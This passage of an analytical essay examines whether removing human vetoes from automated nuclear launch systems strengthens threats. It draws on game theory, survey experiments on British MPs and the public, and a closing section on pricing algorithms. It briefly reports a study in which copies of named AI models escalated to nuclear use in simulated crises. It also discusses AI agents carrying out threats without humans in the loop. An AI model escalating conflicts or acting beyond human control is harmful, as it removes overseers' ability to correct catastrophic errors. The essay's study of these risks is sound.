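This is a convincing argument that the chance is above zero, but it doesn't establish how large the chance is. The same research on anger found that fear makes people more cautious, so a frightened leader might be more likely to hold back. Leaders also can't easily exploit emotion. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was a madman who might do anything, and he instructed his adviser Henry Kissinger to tell Dobrynin that the president was "out of control". The North Vietnamese saw a calculating man who had less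 force to threaten them with every month because his army was going home. Dobrynin took the act as a sign of weakness. A more convincing act might have worked no better, because the target also has to believe that giving in will end the danger.

Pauly and McDermott recommend having two people involved at every point in the launch chain, longer checks on orders, and hotlines between rivals. They do so even though these measures would make an angry launch less likely and so weaken the leverage that their own theory explains.

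There is also historical reason to doubt that wars begin through loss of control at all. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article of the same title, recalls an argument that the historian Marc Trachtenberg made at the end of the Cold War. Strategists had drawn the idea of inadvertent war largely from the outbreak of the First World War, when military timetables supposedly overwhelmed the statesmen. Trachtenberg found almost no factual basis for that story. On his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of strain and let events take their course, which was "only an abdication of control". He also thought the story dangerous, because the prospect of blame helps restrain politicians and the story lets them blame impersonal forces instead.

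Other scholars disputed Trachtenberg's reading of 1914 in a published exchange. Even if he is right, his reading mainly weakens the version of brinkmanship in which events escape people's control. Bethmann's rivals could hardly have predicted when he would stop trying to control events, so they faced a real risk even if he gave up control by choice.

### Small wars between nuclear powers

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in the 1960s that the surer two nuclear powers are that neither can win a nuclear war, the freer they feel to fight smaller wars. This is the stability–instability paradox. Most strategists read it as fairly reassuring, because fear of annihilation limits the fighting and a skirmish is very unlikely to become all-out war. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, defends a less popular reading, in which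 every clash between nuclear powers carries some risk that neither can remove, and states use that risk to win concessions.

Johnson thinks AI-enabled forces increase the risk. They leave less time to think and add to the confusion of fast operations, and people and machines working together can misread a situation in new ways. He illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. Within 85 minutes, an American decision-support system has recommended a limited nuclear strike. Leaders on both sides authorise the escalation, each relying on a system that interprets the other side's moves as preparation for an attack. Investigators later take comfort that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. In the other, a Chinese drone swarm that has lost contact with its controllers attacks an American aircraft carrier.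 The fighting escalates until China detonates a nuclear device high above the ocean near Hawaii.

The first story fits Pauly and McDermott's argument well, since people keep the final say throughout and this does not save them. But Johnson offers both stories as illustrations, not predictions, and a story can show only that a path to nuclear war is conceivable. Johnson himself notes that commanders might instead have bought time to deliberate.

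Even if he is right about the risk, governments might not be able to use it as a threat. A government that trusts in the nuclear cap won't feel the danger and so has no reason to give way. Both sides would then be running Schelling's risk without the bargaining power it was supposed to bring.

### Setting the odds

To use chance as a threat, a leader has to raise the risk by about the right amount, which in Powell's model requires small steps. Suppose the two sides in the table could only take a step with a 2% risk and then one with a 12% risk. Whichever side took the 2% step first would win, even if the other cared more about the prize, because the 12% reply would exceed both sides' limits.

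Leaders can't tell a step that carries a 2% risk of nuclear war from one that carries a 12% risk, because no crisis has ever ended in nuclear war and they have no record from which to estimate the odds. Pauly and McDermott cite research showing that people at the top of organisations overestimate their own control, which would lead them to underestimate the chance of an accident. Leaders also tend to see their rivals as more united and disciplined than they are, so one side may mistake the other's accident for a deliberate act and respond to it as one.

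The leader also has to be able to end the risk once the other side complies. In 1757 the French general Louis-Joseph de Montcalm besieged the British at Fort William Henry with the help of warriors from many Indigenous nations. He warned the defenders that once his guns opened fire he might not be able to restrain these allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. The warriors, whose only pay was to be plunder, felt cheated by the terms and attacked the retreating column. Montcalm couldn't control them even though the British had done what he asked.

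Better control would not necessarily make the practice safer. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who compared better control to fitting better brakes to the cars in a game of chicken. The drivers would go faster, because they need the same amount of danger to frighten each other.

Some scholars doubt that leaders often practice brinkmanship. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann call the idea "the brinkmanship myth" because, they argue, leaders in a crisis mostly try to stay in control. In the roundtable, Joshua Rovner raises the possibility that such threats neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein points to the war in Ukraine, where the United States answered Russian nuclear threats with a warning that left very little to chance, promising a severe conventional response to any use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Pauly and McDermott reply that chance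 is present in a crisis even when leaders try to avoid it, but they concede that the net effect of the kind of threat Schelling described is unclear.

Leaders can probably raise or lower the risk roughly, but they can't match it precisely to a rival's limit. A frightened rival may give in long before anyone reaches a limit, but the total risk can also pass what either side would have agreed to at the start. Alerts are the most usable of the arrangements because the rival can see them and a leader can call them off. A deliberately slow or unreliable override is probably the least usable. Its owner fixes the odds when building the system and has no good way to prove them to the rival, who runs the same risk of a false launch even if it never crosses the line.

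## The case for keeping the veto

### A machine that carries out its errors

An owner who relies on an irrevocable machine has to choose the response before knowing the facts. This makes the threat credible, but it also means nobody can correct a mistake. The sensors may falsely indicate an attack, or detect a real explosion that the designers did not plan for, such as an accident with the country's own weapons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a false positive could be disastrous if an AI agent carries out threats with no human in the loop.

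Schwartz and Horowitz list further ways for an automated launch system to go wrong. A hostile group could hack it to start a war between two of its enemies. Programs that learn from data are hard to inspect, and no one has data from real nuclear wars to train them on. Computers also act too fast for people to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, the destruction from a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

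Real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the sensors are good. Suppose a real attack would come once in 1,000 years and the sensors raise a false alarm once in 10 years. About 99 alarms in 100 are then false. Sensors that raise a tenth as many false alarms reduce this only to about 91 in 100. A more effective deterrent increases the share of false alarms because it prevents real attacks but not false alarms. If it cut real attacks to one in 10,000 years, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false even with the better sensors.

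A person improves on these odds only by knowing or noticing something that the machine's output doesn't reflect. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did so in 1983 when he judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer error. Petrov may have been unusual, since people often trust a machine's output too readily.

### Safety in return for compliance

Mistakes also damage assurance, the promise to spare a target who complies, which Schelling thought every threat needed. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have studied threats at length and neglected assurances. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, notes that American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on the estimate, although few states can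 make stronger threats. He blames what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable make the assurance less believable.

Cebul and colleagues tested part of this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. When the scenario made China stronger, respondents believed its threats more and its assurances less. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible. The respondents were members of the public weighing the risk that China would make further demands, so extending the result to machines is an inference. Automation may resemble extra power, in that it makes punishment for defiance more certain but also gives the target a new reason to fear undeserved punishment.

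The closest historical parallel is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which Pauly recounts in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book. The local commander had ordered the raid prepared, partly to make his threat to bomb the city more believable. The city surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. Pauly also describes WannaCry, a computer virus that locked the files on 230,000 machines in 2017 and demanded $300 to $600 to release them. Victims had little reason to think that paying would work, and after a week only about 300 had paid. Some of the others probably had copies of their files or didn't need them, so doubt about the hackers' promise can't explain all the refusals.

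However, a threat can still deter a rival even if the machine might misfire. In the earlier example, if no one can recall the machine, the rival loses 100 by crossing the line, while its expected loss from holding back is only 100 times the chance of a misfire. A rival with just those two choices still holds back.

The rival may have a third choice, which is to attack the machine. Suppose the machine has a 2% chance each year of misfiring and punishing the rival by mistake, or about 18% over ten years. Suppose also that an attack would disable the machine 85% of the time and trigger the punishment otherwise. The rival would attack, because its chance of being punished is 15% if it attacks and about 18% if it waits ten years. If a human veto cut the yearly risk of a misfire to 0.2%, the ten-year risk would be only about 2%. The rival would then leave the machine alone unless it thought the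 owner was more than about 87% likely to veto the punishment for a failed attack.

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus conclude from a formal model that threats are useful in most negotiations, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

A machine could also be better than a person at sparing those who comply. In 1941, by Pauly's account, Japan twice moved towards American terms for lifting an oil embargo, and each time President Franklin Roosevelt added conditions. Japanese leaders concluded that the pressure would never end and chose war. A program with fixed terms would not have raised its demands. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Because today's leaders cannot guarantee what their successors will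 do, Patell and Guest consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared action very hard or impossible, whoever holds office.

Automation can therefore reassure a rival who fears bad faith but alarm one who fears malfunction. The argument for the veto is strongest when an error-prone system threatens something irreversible, because one misfire would then do more harm than many broken promises.

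### Bargaining, correcting and answering for the act

A leader who can stop a punishment can also bargain over it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States threatened to invade Cuba unless the Soviet Union removed its missiles. President John F. Kennedy also promised not to invade if it did, and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Pauly sides with a minority of scholars who think the promise alone would have been enough. He cites Russian archives showing that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October without the missile trade. A machine set to strike at a deadline might have detected that the missiles were gone, but it could not have made a new offer or extended the deadline.

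Hammond and colleagues suggest designing AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. Such systems would be less rigid, but they would also restore the weakness that automation was meant to remove. A rival who knows that the machine will renegotiate can defy it and then ask for better terms, much as the seller in Schelling's house sale could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet.

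A human veto also lets leaders partly correct a mistake. If one missile is launched by accident, a leader can hold back the others, warn the target and offer compensation. Leaders do not always use this freedom well, and Pauly warns them against becoming so committed to a threat that they cannot "take yes for an answer".

Someone who holds a veto can also be held responsible for how they use it. Trachtenberg thought that the prospect of blame helps restrain politicians. A leader who expects to be blamed has reason to question a warning and look for an alternative to launching. If a machine launches by itself, the officials who switched it on can blame the programmers, who can blame the sensors or their instructions. One contributor to the RJISSF roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article argued that so much depends on individual leaders that observers should study their "every tic and tendency".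 The public can at least do that when a person has the final say.

Supporters of automation can reply that whoever switches the machine on is responsible for what it does, just as someone who sets a trap is responsible for the injuries it causes. That is true, but the person who switches it on approves a general rule without knowing the case in which it will kill. Accountability is also part of the reason the veto weakens the threat, because a leader who expects to answer for millions of deaths is more likely to hold back, and a rival can count on that.

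### The pressure to remove it

A state's decision to give up the veto affects what its rival does. A rival facing a machine that no one can overrule may fear a mistaken launch that would destroy its own forces. It then has reason to keep more weapons on alert, give its commanders more authority or build such a machine itself, and each of these shortens the time both sides have to check a warning. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated threats to make people in the target country favour more military spending and oppose giving up their own nuclear weapons. They noted that the threatener would face these consequences later, whereas it would gain credibility during the crisis.

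A simple game shows why both sides might remove their vetoes even though both would be safer keeping them. Suppose a state that removes its veto wins a concession worth b = 5 from a rival that keeps its veto. Each automated system also causes each side an expected accident loss of a = 2. If only one side removes its veto, it gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the other gets −5 − 2 = −7. If both do, neither wins a concession and each gets −2 − 2 = −4. In each cell of the table, the first number is state A's result and the second is state B's.

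| | B keeps its veto | B removes its veto |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its veto** | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| **A removes its veto** | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

If B keeps its veto, A gets 3 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. If B removes its veto, A gets −4 by removing its own and −7 by keeping it. Removal is better for A by b − a = 3 in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore remove their vetoes and get −4 each, although each would have got 0 if both had kept them. The concession only moves value from one side to the other, while accidents are a loss to both, and each side ignores the half of that loss that falls on its rival.

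Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats the choice between limiting and speeding up work on drones that kill without human confirmation in the same way. Both states in the table would gain from a binding agreement to keep their vetoes. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, as Paul Scharre and Michael Depp noted in an interview with War on the Rocks. But such a statement does not let either side inspect the other's system.

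The table leaves out the possibility that two irrevocable threats meet and neither side can back down, as with Kahn's rival doomsday machines. Suppose this possibility lowers each side's payoff by a further 4, so that removing both vetoes gives −8 each. A state whose rival has removed its veto now does better to keep its own and accept −7. The game has become chicken, with two stable outcomes. In each, one side removes its veto and the other keeps its veto and gives way.

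The advantage goes to whoever moves first, and Hammond and colleagues warn of this kind of commitment race between AI agents. A state in a hurry will test its system less, which raises the expected harm from accidents for everybody. If neither state can see what the other has done, A still does better on average by removing its veto, as long as it thinks the chance that B has already done so is below 75%. At 50%, removal is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −2.5 on average, and keeping the veto is worth 0.5 × −7 = −3.5. If both states reason this way, both will remove their vetoes and produce the collision that each expected the other to avoid.

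*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises between AI models, describes something similar as a "credibility trap". Two copies of Claude, which had a record of carrying out its threats, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. But two copies of Gemini, whose threats had little credibility, reached nuclear use on the first turn, and two copies of GPT-5.2, whose threats were highly credible, took until the sixth and played for forty turns. These results are consistent with credible threats on both sides speeding up a conflict, but they do not show that credibility was the cause.

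The temptation to remove the veto disappears if accidents are harmful enough. With a = 6, a state that removes its veto alone gets 5 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if both kept theirs. If its rival has removed its veto, keeping its own gives −11 and removing it gives −12, before counting any collision. Each state therefore does better by keeping its veto whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement. The dispute is partly about the size of the concession that removal wins and the harm from the accidents it causes. A government that overestimates the concession or underestimates the accidents may remove its veto when it should not.

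### The reply

Opponents of the veto can answer that failed deterrence also kills people. Suppose the yearly chance that a rival attacks because it expects restraint is 1% with the veto and 0.4% without it, and that the veto would catch every false alarm. If the machine has a 0.3% yearly chance of misfiring, removing the veto lowers the total risk of war from 1% to 0.7%. If the chance of a misfire is 0.9%, removing the veto raises the total to 1.3%. Removal can therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on these numbers, and nobody has good estimates of them for nuclear weapons.

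They can also point out that a veto may stop justified retaliation. An officer may refuse a valid order, or a leader may mistake a real attack for a computer error. This mistake is more likely because real attacks are rare, and a person who has seen only false alarms learns to dismiss them. An attacker might even set off several false alarms on purpose before the real strike.

Supporters of the veto can partly answer this by pointing out that a leader who wrongly holds back can still retaliate hours later, when the evidence is clear, but nobody can recall a missile launched in error. This argument holds only if the country has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons, and someone with the authority to use them, would survive the first attack. A state without one may have only a few minutes to decide, and if it wrongly holds back it may not get another chance.

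## Do people give way to an automated nuclear threat?

The argument for removing the veto assumes that a rival expects a person, but not a machine, to hold back. There are almost no historical cases to test this on, since Khrushchev's talk of rockets that would fly automatically was only a verbal threat and the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore ran three survey experiments in Britain, two on the public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs). They registered their predictions beforehand, so they could not change them to fit the results.

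### The scenario

In a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended five years earlier, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia. Britain is bound to help under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

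In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the automated version, a computer would make it "rather than Putin". In this version he also announces that Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch a weapon by themselves if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

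*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that every respondent first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures credibility. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain crossing it, which measures whether the threat works. Finally, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line.

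In the two public studies, each person read either the human-controlled or the automated version. Each MP read both, in random order, because comparing each person's two answers gives a more precise result from a small sample. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
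|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Text says a computer would decide | yes | no | no |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

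### What the public answered

In the first study, 20% of people who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled version. Support for crossing it differed less, and was between 42% and 47% in both groups. Much of the rise in strong opposition therefore came from people who would not have supported the strike anyway.

Making the nuclear threat explicit had at least as large an effect as automating it. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia was 54% after the vague warning and 45% after either explicit threat. The share of respondents who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%.

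Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. In the first study, they attribute just over a quarter of the effect to that belief. The rest must have come from something else, such as fear of an accident or horror at the idea of automating the threat.

Fear of an accident does not easily explain why people would give way to an automated threat. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. On these averages, it made obeying Putin and defying him seem more dangerous by about the same amount, so it added no reason to obey, which is the problem of assurance again. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a higher risk of accidents might still encourage the target to give way, as it does in brinkmanship. That would make sense if Putin would switch the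 machine off in return, but his threat in the scenario includes no such offer.

The predicted backlash did not appear. People who read the automated version were not significantly more hostile to Russia, more supportive of military spending or less willing to give up British nuclear weapons than those who read the human-controlled version. Respondents already felt so threatened that their answers could not change much.

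### The missing sentence about the computer

For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin. They reasoned that a real system might well include an override, so the original wording was unusually strong. The new text still described the response as completely automated, but a careful reader could suppose that someone in Moscow might be able to stop it.

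Respondents still found the automated threat more credible than the human-controlled one. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz reported a gap of over 13 points in a sample of over 1,000 people, apparently from this study. But the effect on willingness to back down, though in the expected direction, was no longer statistically significant.

The experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of a possible override, so they cannot show that it takes away the threat's power while leaving it believable. The two studies used different people five months apart, and an effect that is significant in one sample but not in the other may be about the same size in both. A proper test would include three versions in the same survey: Putin decides, a machine decides but Putin can stop it, and a machine decides and nobody can stop it. If the strong claim about automation is right, answers to the second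 version should look like answers to the first.

Even in the first study, the automated version changed more than who decides. It included an extra public announcement by Putin, which put his reputation at stake a second time. It mentioned artificial intelligence, so some people may have reacted to AI rather than to the loss of a human veto. Its trigger was also slightly broader, covering even the deployment of strike aircraft, which may have made a mistaken launch easier to imagine.

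### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs answered in almost the reverse way to the second public sample. They were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin decided and 39.1% when the machine did, and the chance of a mistaken launch at 26.3% and 28.2% respectively.

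These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals count on human restraint. The MPs saw a better than one-in-three chance that Putin would carry out the threat himself. In the example at the start, a 17% chance of punishment was enough to deter. If MPs think this way about Putin, removing his veto could add little to the threat's credibility, and the survey showed no detectable increase.

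Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the MPs backed down anyway. One is that the MPs may have made the same best guess in both cases but felt less sure of it for the machine, which is new and cannot be bargained with. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God in case hell exists. The comparison doesn't quite work, because both versions threatened a nuclear strike and the MPs thought it about equally likely in each. Someone who weighs only the odds and the damage would treat a 39% chance the same however sure they were of it. The explanation works only if the MPs disliked unclear odds for their own sake, as many people do. The survey did not ask them how sure they were.

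The other explanation is that an unprecedented machine gives a politician a better excuse. An MP who votes to abandon Estonia can tell constituents that nobody could have reasoned with a computer. This fits evidence that politicians attend to public opinion on such questions. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American officials were more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a non-nuclear state when the public supported it. If the excuse is what matters, the threat can work without being more believable.

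A simpler possibility is that the MPs expected a worse war from the machine. They estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one weapon, not how many. Putin could stop after one, while a machine might go on launching as long as its sensors indicated NATO attacks. That would make the automated threat more frightening even if the chance of nuclear use were the same.

The nine-point gap among 117 MPs amounts to about ten or eleven people, so any explanation rests on a small number of responses. If automation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p ≈ .02). The result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from one or two points to about seventeen. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the sample matched the House of Commons fairly well by party, with 67% Labour members against 61% in the House. They also cite a review of 162 paired experiments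 in which leaders and the public nearly always responded in the same direction. The MPs' answers on credibility and accidents are therefore a little surprising, and a second sample of politicians might answer differently.

People answering a questionnaire also don't face the pressure of a crisis. An MP deciding about a real invasion would hear from party leaders, allies and voters, and might be angry or frightened. Weeks after the MPs answered, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Such a statement makes it harder for his party to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". No other team appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

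### Bluffing about the machine

In the scenario given to respondents, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine existed, whereas a real government would hear only a claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think the technology is now advanced enough to make that claim sound feasible. It is less certain that any leader would really hand over the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so, and cites China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

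A leader who had built nothing could also gain by claiming to have a machine, so how far a rival should believe the claim depends on how many leaders would bluff, and that depends on the penalty for being caught. Suppose that one leader in twenty would really give a machine the power to launch, and that the others would always hold back. If there were no penalty for bluffing, all twenty would make the claim, and a rival who heard it would still put the chance that it was true at 5%. If only one in ten of the others bluffed, the claim would be true in about 34% of cases, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) = 0.34. Only the second figure is above the 17% threshold, so the claim would deter a rival only in that case.

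A leader who announces an automated nuclear system and then does nothing when NATO crosses the line loses face at home and will find it harder to convince anyone the next time. However, a leader who is losing a war may care little about the next time. A government could avoid this risk by hinting at a system without claiming to have one, much as the United States leaves unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan. Hints may not frighten people much, though, since the vague warning in the surveys worked less well than the explicit threats.

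Espionage can do more, because a spy or an intercepted message might show that the machine does not exist. Suppose everyone without the machine bluffs, but foreign intelligence exposes half of the bluffs and never doubts a true claim. The surviving claims are then true about 9.5% of the time, up from 5% but still too low to deter in the example. Spies are also better at finding an override than at showing that there is none. An intercepted order to switch the system on would confirm everything the respondents were told, but the system might still have an off switch known only to Putin and a few engineers.

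This makes the 12.3-point effect more like an upper limit than an estimate for a real crisis. If people thought the claim had a one-in-four chance of being true, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the effect on credibility would be about 3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz would reply that even a small chance of a runaway machine may worry leaders more than this calculation suggests, and the MPs' answers give them some support.

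### The record of nuclear threats

A small difference in credibility matters only if nuclear threats work often enough for it to decide the outcome. The best-known evidence indicates that they do not. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats, which are meant to force a change rather than prevent one, and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states.

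In the chapter *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examine 210 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the threatener having to use force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time (ten cases), and other states 32%. After adjusting for conventional strength, stakes and other factors, the gap is similar, at 29% against 41%, but it is not statistically significant. The results give no sign that nuclear weapons helped, but they do not show that the weapons made threats less effective.

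Their explanation has three parts. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or freeing hostages, which these demands often involve. Using them would do the threatener enormous political and economic harm. And the threatener's own survival is rarely at stake, so accepting that harm is seldom worthwhile. The United States could not get its embassy hostages back from Iran in 1979 through threats, although Iran would have lost little by releasing them.

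Sechser and Fuhrmann answer the objection that nuclear states may pick harder fights. They found the opposite on their own measure, since 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72% of other states' demands. Reviewers in *Roundtable XI-15*, from the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, raised the subtler objection that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort the comparison. One reviewer also doubted that it was always sound to label one side the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis.

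Downes and Glaser (2024) raise a more damaging objection in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, which is that most of these cases are threats made by nuclear states but not threats to use nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, South Africa never mentioned a bomb when it told its neighbours to stop helping the African National Congress. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge the distinction, and say they were testing the common view that nuclear weapons matter in every crisis. Counting only demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use, Downes and Glaser find ten since 1945, of which about 30% succeeded. The ten include the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban crisis of 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to settle much, since three successes in ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

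The Estonian scenario doesn't fit neatly into either count. Russia has already taken the territory and wants NATO to leave it alone, which is closer to deterrence and should be easier than compelling someone to act. But this failed in the nearest real case, in 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir near Kargil, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought to get the land back.

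Automation addresses only part of Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation. The consequences of a launch would not deter a machine, but a leader still has to decide to switch it on, and one who would not risk nuclear war over a border province has the same reason not to let a computer risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the claim would be less believable when the stakes are low. Removing the veto therefore shifts the rival's doubt to whether the leader would switch the machine on.

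An unexpected announcement in the middle of a crisis could still change the rival's mind. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, separate crises that a target entered knowing the nuclear risk from those in which the threat came as a surprise. In the first kind, both sides have already shown that they are willing to run the risk, so the size of their arsenals does little to predict who will win. In the second, the target has to reconsider, and a state that can do far more nuclear damage than its opponent has an advantage. A sudden claim that a computer now controls the launch might therefore sway a country without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Russia would not have the same advantage against NATO, which has nuclear weapons.

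## How a pricing algorithm commits a firm, and how a manual override undoes it

Many firms now let software set their prices. A pricing algorithm is a rule that turns information, usually including rivals' prices, into the firm's own price. It can commit a firm because the software acts far more often than anyone rewrites it, so between rewrites the firm's response to any move by a rival is already fixed. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, quote a vendor that invites sellers to "set it and forget it". They also cite a website that recommends such software because it removes the rash decisions a person might make in the moment.

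The commitment is usually to a high price. A firm wants its rival to believe that it will keep its price high, because the rival will then charge more too. But once the rival charges more, the firm can often gain by undercutting it slightly, so the promise is hard to believe while a manager can still change the price.

### Two firms and a promise

Suppose firms A and B sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each firm sells

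1 − its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price.

A firm's profit is its price times its sales. Its most profitable price is 0.5 + 0.25 × the rival's price. If both firms set their prices at the same time, each price must be the most profitable reply to the other, which happens only when both charge 0.667. Each firm then earns 0.444.

Now suppose A can bind itself to a price that B sees before choosing its own. A knows how B will reply to any price, so it picks the most profitable one, 0.714. B replies with 0.679. A earns 0.446 and B earns 0.460. Both earn more than before, and B gains more than A because it slightly undercuts a rival that cannot respond. Unlike a driver who throws out his steering wheel and wins at the other driver's expense, a firm that binds itself to a high price helps its competitor.

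A has an incentive to break its promise. Once B is charging 0.679, A's most profitable price is 0.670, which would raise its profit from 0.446 to 0.448. A manager who can override the software will make that change. B expects this and charges 0.667 instead of 0.679, and the manager's best reply is also 0.667. Both firms are back where they started, each earning 0.444. The manager is like the third party in Schelling's house sale, who could release the buyer from his bet.

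Economists have long known about this kind of price leadership, but many doubted that it described real markets. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019; journal version 2023), Brown and MacKay describe the objection that one firm has to honour a commitment against its own interest while the other reacts. They think investment in pricing technology answers this objection by making the commitment credible.

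A manager could also keep the promise out of self-interest. Overriding gains A about 0.002 in the first period. If B then stopped believing A and prices fell back to 0.667 for good, A would lose about 0.002 in every later period. A manager who values profit in each period more than half as much as profit in the period before would therefore leave the price alone, provided B believed the manager was that patient. An override undoes the commitment completely only when the manager is short-sighted or the rival thinks so. A firm that lacks this patience, or can't prove it, can use software to commit to the price instead.

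### Speed and commitment

In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, Firm A has a pricing algorithm and Firm B does not. Firm B can change its price only once per period and cares only about that period's profit. Firm A chooses a starting price for each period and a rule for changing it after seeing B's price.

The first parameter, α, measures speed as the share of each period during which A's revised price applies. If A can change its price every 15 minutes and B every hour, A spends the first quarter of the hour at its starting price and the rest at a price that takes B's into account, so α is 3/4. When α is 0, the firms price simultaneously, and when it is 1, A reacts instantly.

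The other parameter, γ, measures commitment. At the start of each period, with probability γ, A can neither change its algorithm nor change its price by hand. Otherwise it can do both. The effect also depends on how much A values future profits, since a firm that ignores them gains nothing from being bound in later periods.

Brown and MacKay chose γ to represent firms that reprogram their software infrequently, and they don't model a manager with an override. Using γ to represent an override extends their model. The extension fits most easily when the manager can reset the price at any time, which puts A in the same position as γ = 0.

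With commitment but no speed advantage, the model gives the price leadership of the worked example. If A cares as much about later periods as about the present one, its price in that example comes to

1.25 / (1.875 − 0.125 × γ).

This gives a price of 0.667 when γ is 0 and approaches 0.714 as γ approaches 1. When γ is 0.5, A charges 0.690 and keeps about three quarters of the extra profit that full commitment would bring. An occasional chance to override is therefore much less damaging than a permanent one. Similarly, a nuclear threat can remain credible despite some chance of a veto.

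If A has speed but no commitment, B becomes the leader and A the follower, because B knows that A's software will reply to whatever price B charges. In the worked example, B charges 0.714, A's software replies with 0.679, and A earns the larger profit, 0.460. As in the main result of Brown and MacKay's earlier paper, the faster firm charges less and earns more than an otherwise identical rival. A manual override changes nothing here, because the manager would have chosen 0.679 anyway.

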